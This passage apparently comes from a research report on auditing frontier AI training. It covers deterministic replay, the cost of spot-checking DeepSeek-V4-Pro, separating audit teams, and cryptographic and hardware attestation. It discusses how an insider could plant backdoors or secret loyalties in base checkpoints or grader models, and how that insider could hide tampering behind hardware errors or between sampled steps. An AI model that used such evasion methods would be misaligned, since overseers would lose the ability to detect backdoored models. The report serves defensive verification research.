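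Hu and colleagues' system cannot exactly repeat rollouts that use tools over several turns, because tool calls take different amounts of time in each run and requests therefore reach the model in a different order. This is a serious obstacle to re-running the whole process from scratch, but it should matter much less to an auditor who works from a log. The recorded tool results are available immediately, and with batch invariance and a recorded seed for each request, the order of arrival should not affect the generated text.

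Large models are split across several GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs can change the output even with batch-invariant programs, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out. An auditor with fewer GPUs than the trainer would need software that also removes this difference.

Developers could also lose batch invariance without noticing. They increasingly use AI agents to write faster GPU programs, and these agents usually aim for speed and approximate correctness. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published programs of this kind where batch invariance was relevant and found that 19 lacked it. Adding a batch-invariance test to the agents' work raised the proportion of new programs that passed from 68% to 92% and kept most of the speed gain.

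DeepSeek-V4's training and generation programs match bit for bit, which shows that a large developer can adopt batch invariance throughout. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two programs that add numbers in the same order. One handles a whole text on a single processor, and the other spreads the text over several when processors would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure. It also logs rollouts token by token, so it appears to have most of what a second team would need to check its reinforcement learning.

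### What outsiders could repeat: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs, the prompts for reinforcement learning, the training code, and the model's weights after each stage. An auditor could therefore test each stage separately. For preference training, the auditor would start from the published fine-tuned model, train it on the published pairs, and compare the result with the next published model.

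The reinforcement learning would be harder to check. Anyone with the prompts and the grading code can run this stage again, but the new run will generate different rollouts. An exact replay would need either the original rollouts with their rewards and probabilities, or a fully deterministic system and the original seeds.

Even the earlier stages might not match exactly. Hatta points out that releasing every component of a model does not ensure that someone who rebuilds it will get identical weights. If the original training was not deterministic, an innocent mismatch would look the same as tampering, and the auditor would have to compare the models' behaviour instead.

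Tülu 3 also starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public but whose pretraining data is not. A perfect replay of the post-training would leave Meta's training unchecked. The institute's later Olmo 3 models do not have this problem, because their pretraining data is public too.

### Backdoors in the base checkpoint

The hash of a base checkpoint shows that the trainer and the auditor started from the same file, but not how that file was made. If the checkpoint contains a backdoor that survives post-training, an exact replay will produce the same backdoored model, and the weights will match.

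*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed experimentally that such backdoors can survive all three stages. One likely reason is that clean post-training data does not contain the trigger, so nothing in it directly corrects the hidden behaviour. The smallest amount of poison whose effects survive post-training is unknown.

An insider who knows that the company re-runs only the post-training has a reason to tamper with the model before that stage. The easiest time might be just before the trainer hashes the base checkpoint, when a single edit to the file would be enough. To guard against this, the company should record the hash as soon as pretraining ends, keep it where the post-training team cannot change it, and re-run at least the last part of pretraining to confirm that it produces that file.

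A company that builds on another developer's model usually cannot re-run that developer's training. Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and could re-run all of its own training, which took 85% of the compute, but this would not show how Moonshot trained that model. It could at least rule out Cursor's own staff as the source of an undeclared change.

The models that help with post-training need the same scrutiny. A grader with a secret loyalty could reward answers that serve that loyalty, and a specialist model could pass its loyalty on to the model that imitates it. The auditor's re-run would reproduce these effects exactly without exposing them, so each grader and specialist needs its own hash and audit.

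## What a second run of a frontier model would take

No large developer appears to have announced that a separate team repeated one of its pretraining runs from start to finish. Microsoft comes closest, since its engineers repeat some steps after hardware failures and check that the losses match. The price of a second run therefore has to be estimated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient example because DeepSeek has published the model's size and the amount of training data.

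### The cost of the computation

For each token, training takes about six operations per weight: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and about twice as many in the backward pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but each token passes through only a few of its experts, so only 49 billion weights are active at a time. With 33 trillion tokens, pretraining took about

6 × (49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

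This leaves out some of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and any steps that DeepSeek repeated after a jump in the loss.

An NVIDIA H100 can in theory perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their maximum speed during pretraining. Customers were paying $2.74 per hour to rent an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

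| | At 35% of maximum speed | At 15% of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 7.8 million | 18.2 million |
| Full repeat | $21 million | $50 million |
| Repeat of 1% of the steps | $210,000 | $500,000 |
| Time for a full repeat on 10,000 H100s | 32 days | 76 days |

At the median advertised price of $3.53, a full repeat would cost $27 million to $64 million, excluding post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no GPU-hours to check these figures against.

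An auditor who wants an exact match usually needs the type of GPU the trainer used, so they can't just rent the cheapest. The B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, is a little over twice as fast as the H100, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its implied price at $9.52 per hour in late November. A repeat on B200s at 35% of their maximum speed would cost about $33 million. GPUs may also be unavailable at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A large developer would probably use its own GPUs, and the main drawback would then be delaying other work by a month or more.

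Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, four times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for that run. Developers also use computing power for experiments, abandoned runs and smaller models, which an auditor does not need to repeat. Repeating the whole final run would therefore add less than 100% to the computing bill for research.

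### Storing a run that others can replay

A checkpoint for exact replay must include the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. DeepSeek used an optimizer called Muon for most of the model, which keeps one average per weight where Adam keeps two. If both the weights and the averages are 32-bit numbers, which take up four bytes each, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up

1.6 trillion × (4 + 4) bytes = 12.8 terabytes.

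An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an auditor would need at least 160 H100s to hold this state, and more for the calculations. Volunteers with one GPU each could audit Open-1B, but not a model of this size.

DeepSeek's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so training would have taken about 350,000 steps, or somewhat more because the early batches were smaller. Saving the state after every step would take 4.5 million terabytes. The rest of the transcript would be much smaller, with 132 terabytes of training data at four bytes per token and 11 megabytes of 256-bit hashes, one for each step.

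Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but makes each spot-check longer. The table below assumes that the auditor replays 29 segments on H100s running at 35% of their maximum speed. Replaying 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a run in which one-tenth of the segments are false. Storage is priced at $45 per terabyte, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive.

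| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for checkpoints | Cost of drives | Cost of replaying 29 segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45,000 terabytes | $2.0 million | $0.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 300 | 15,000 terabytes | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 4,500 terabytes | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $2.0 million |

Storage in a data centre costs more than bare drives, but the company could reuse it for later runs. It could also save space by selecting the segments during training and deleting the other checkpoints, as Nguyen and colleagues did in SciCheck.

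A second run would need extra records for the steps after a jump in the loss, when DeepSeek used older weights to choose experts. Recording the six experts chosen for each token in each of 58 layers would take about 66 gigabytes per step, at two bytes per choice. After about 50 such steps, a 16-bit copy of the older weights would take less space.

The original run must also be deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. It would be higher for models that split each matrix multiplication among several GPUs, because the available deterministic communication settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. If 8.2% applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, determinism would add $1.7 million, more than the cheapest spot-check in the table. Making results match across different hardware would cost far more. At Open-1B's slowdown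 of five to seven times, the original run alone would cost over $100 million.

A large developer could easily afford a spot-check, but it would probably miss a small change. With checkpoints every 300 steps, the run has about 1,165 segments, and checking 29 of them would have a 2.5% chance of including a single altered one. Replaying the last 5% of the run in full would add about $1.1 million and cover one of the best places to hide a backdoor, but checking all the rest would require a full repeat.

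### Keeping the two teams apart

A second run offers little protection if one person can alter both runs. For rival states that have agreed to limit AI development, Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The auditor supplies and operates the computers, while the trainer supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building. Inside a company, the audit team could run its own machines with its own administrators, and the security department could control outgoing data.

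The auditor may still inherit weaknesses from the trainer's equipment. A hidden flaw in a type of chip could affect both runs, so Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding the AI chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers that the auditor trusts. The auditor could also convert some of the code to run on different chips, or simulate the original chips in software. One expert they interviewed estimated that simulation would take about 10,000 times as long, which limits it to very small tests. If a company is worried about its own staff, then shared passwords, administrators and software libraries seem more likely weaknesses than the chips. The auditor should build the software itself from reviewed source code, using diverse double-compiling if it distrusts the compiler.

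Malicious training code, which a re-run would simply repeat, needs separate treatment. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that claims to train a model but actually overwrites its weights with finished values hidden in the data. Their remedy is to require the code to follow the structure of ordinary training:

g<sub>i</sub> = gradient of the loss on batch X<sub>i</sub> with weights W<sub>i</sub>

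W<sub>i+1</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> + u(g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>i</sub>)

The trainer supplies the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the update rule u as separate functions. The auditor runs each in isolation, so u, for example, receives gradients but cannot read the training data. The auditor can also replace the backward pass with a version already known to be correct, and limit u to a short program, for instance under 10,000 characters. That leaves the forward pass and the loss as the main places to look for malicious code. This would make an audit much more informative, but the weights would match exactly only if the replacement backward pass rounded the same way as the original.

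Neither team should be able to change the records. The training team could deposit the data, code and settings with a custodian, such as the security department, before the auditor draws the seed. During the run, it would send the custodian a hash of each checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest an early test to confirm that the deposited files are the ones in use. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer must perform one complete training step on them from the committed starting weights. In their system the trainer proves the result cryptographically, but an internal auditor could repeat the step instead. The test wouldn't prevent later changes, but it would reveal an incorrect or incomplete deposit before the company had spent millions of dollars on training.

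### The risk of theft

An audit gives more people access to the weights, and a replayable run produces hundreds of complete checkpoints that someone might steal. DeepSeek published its final weights, so it would lose little if someone stole the last checkpoint, but most leading developers keep theirs secret. The training data and code may be valuable too.

The auditor can report a result without releasing any of this material. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test could output a single yes or no. A 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights takes up 3.2 terabytes, so if the audit cluster could send out only one megabyte per day, copying them out would take nearly 9,000 years. This limit would not stop somebody from physically removing a drive, so the cluster would also need physical security and encrypted storage. Even with the limit, a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an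 important algorithm.

The company could run the audit on the training cluster instead of adding a second site, but an attacker who controlled that cluster could then falsify both results. A separate cluster with strict limits on outgoing data seems better, at least for a company that already protects its main cluster well.

### Auditors inside and outside the company

An internal audit team can catch a dishonest engineer, but it may be unable to resist an executive who controls its budget and its members' careers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends outside auditors with access to confidential information, including training processes and records of how the company uses its computing power. Under its proposals, auditors would have to disclose financial ties, people would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and companies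 could not shop around for a favourable auditor. Particularly sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the best of current practice and recommend the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible at present and call for research and trials. Repeating training would suit such a trial because it tests a claim that auditors would otherwise have to accept from the company's records.

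Baker and colleagues also propose checking that a data centre's declared uses account for all of its computing. An auditor might compare declared training runs with the number of GPU-hours available, or use power meters to look for unexplained work. They accept that these measurements have a margin of error, which may be tolerable in an agreement about large-scale AI development. But the check would miss a small backdoor, because training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 420,000 tokens of poison that Souly and colleagues used would take about as much computation as one H100 performs in six minutes.

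Employees may notice what such measurements miss. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues recommend interviewing employees privately and giving whistleblowers protected channels. The more accomplices a scheme needs, the more likely one of them is to report it, so interviews are more useful against a secret loyalty that executives ordered than against one that an engineer added alone.

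### Finding out why two runs differ

If both runs use deterministic software on matching hardware, different results mean that an input differed, somebody changed something, or a machine made an error. DeepSeek adopted determinism partly to find faulty hardware. Google also trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to Baker and colleagues.

The only error rates they give are for memory. One study found up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and another found up to about 30. If each H100 counted as one device, even the higher rate would give only about 0.2 errors in a run of 7.8 million GPU-hours. The true number of hardware errors is probably considerably higher, because a GPU contains several memory devices and the figure excludes silent data corruption, in which faulty circuits miscalculate without crashing. According to Peigné-Lefebvre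 and colleagues, distinguishing such corruption from deliberate changes is an unsolved problem.

That ambiguity could help a dishonest insider. If a run has already had several mismatches due to faulty chips, staff may assume that the next one has the same cause. The insider could also make a change on a machine with a history of errors, or just after a hardware failure, when engineers expect something odd.

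One step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 22 H100-hours, or $61 at the October price, so the auditor can afford to repeat a disputed step on several machines. If only the trainer's result differs, engineers can rerun the step on the original machines. A permanently defective chip may fail again, which would support an innocent explanation. A temporary disturbance, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, leaves no defect, so a correct result on the rerun doesn't prove tampering.

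The difference between the two results can provide further evidence. If adding a particular document to the batch reproduces the trainer's weights exactly, that document almost certainly explains the mismatch. Access logs may then show who added it. An auditor with a suspicion but no candidate document has a much harder task.

If the two teams still disagree, someone independent of both could recompute the step, perhaps on behalf of the company's board. This would settle which weights are correct but not who was responsible for the discrepancy. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence gradually, first asking for clarification and then checking the suspicious area more intensively. In extreme cases, the auditor could demand a pause in computing. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that nobody can commit a serious violation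 through a series of ambiguous ones.

If the company always returns to the last matching checkpoint after a mismatch, whatever the cause, an insider gains nothing from a plausible hardware excuse. The cost depends on how quickly the auditor finds the mismatch. On 10,000 H100s, discarding a day of training would cost about $660,000. If the auditor discovered only after training that an error had occurred halfway through, repeating the second half would cost about $11 million. Managers would then be under considerable pressure to accept the hardware explanation, which is another reason to audit during training. The company should also record every mismatch, since an insider whose first attempt failed might try again.

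### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would let an auditor check the training without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the weights and data secret, which would remove much of the risk of theft. But these proofs are expensive to produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning, took about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model. At that speed, proving 350,000 steps in sequence would take almost three years, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's steps are vastly larger. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would be about $11 trillion.

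Existing systems also convert the model's numbers to exact arithmetic that suits cryptography, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the GPUs performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid both problems by proving only samples of the original floating-point calculation.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash covering the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
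2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. Devices on the network separately hash the messages between machines, so the trainer can't invent the whole record afterwards.
3. The auditor picks a step and a calculation within it. The trainer reruns that part on ordinary GPUs and supplies the intermediate values to a proof program.
4. The program confirms that these values match the earlier hashes, then checks randomly chosen entries of the result against the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

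If 1% of a calculation's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of only 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. But the same check would have less than a 5% chance of catching the error if only one entry in 100,000 were wrong. The auditor must also pick a step that was tampered with, so the design has the same weakness against brief tampering as other spot-checks.

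The design's developers estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because training must be deterministic. They put the added cost of generating the proofs at a fraction of a percent. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a usable prototype to take about three years. Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is proving a backward pass for a network with at least a million weights. According to the paper, nobody has done this. That presumably refers to proofs in floating-point arithmetic, since earlier systems have proved training steps for larger networks by converting the arithmetic to another form. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it could not check DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

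A company auditing its own staff has less need for such secrecy, because it can give a second team controlled access to the weights. If the technical problems can be solved, the proofs would be more valuable to outside auditors and rival states.

### Attested hardware

Another substitute is to use hardware to certify the original run. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, and the security company Mithril Security. AICert relies on Trusted Platform Modules, security chips that most servers already contain. When a server starts, the module records hashes of the server's basic software and important system files. A signed certificate then links these hashes to the training code, the data and the finished weights. Anyone with the approved files can compare their hashes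 with those in the certificate.

Attestation takes no second run, and it would work even if the training were not deterministic. Aguirre and Millet saw it as necessary because they considered retraining too expensive and unlikely to give the same weights. Later deterministic runs by DeepSeek and Microsoft have weakened the concern about matching weights, but the cost of retraining remains a good argument for attestation.

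The prototype covers only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and no outside party had audited it when the article appeared. Aguirre and Millet write that a certificate can show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also acknowledge that the project does not detect poisoned data. The second statement is safer to rely on, because a certificate can show that the trainer used the declared files but not that those files are safe. A model trained on declared files that contained a backdoor would still receive a valid certificate.

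The auditor must also trust the security hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in this kind of technology from Intel and AMD. They add that NVIDIA's leading AI chips lack a separate, dedicated security module. Purpose-built chips might be safer, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years to develop and install.

| Method | Extra cost | What the auditor has to trust | Stage of development |
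|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeat | About the cost of the original run, plus storage and determinism | The audit team's computers, software and staff | Practical for small models, with no announced example at the frontier |
| Spot-check | About $1 million to $2 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plus determinism | The same, and that no tampering falls between the samples | Researchers have tested it on small models and fine-tuning |
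| Cryptographic proofs | An estimated 2% to 10% of training cost, plus a fraction of a percent for the proofs | The cryptography, the checking program and the network devices | Design only at frontier scale |
| Attested hardware | No published figure for large-scale training | The makers of the security hardware and the approved software | Prototype for fine-tuning |

Attestation would suit a company worried about its own engineers better than rival states worried about each other's chips. The company already relies on its suppliers, and most of its engineers have no physical access to the servers. The company could require a certificate for every part of a run and replay any segment where a certificate was missing or the recorded software had changed. An insider would then have to defeat the security hardware as well as avoid the random checks.
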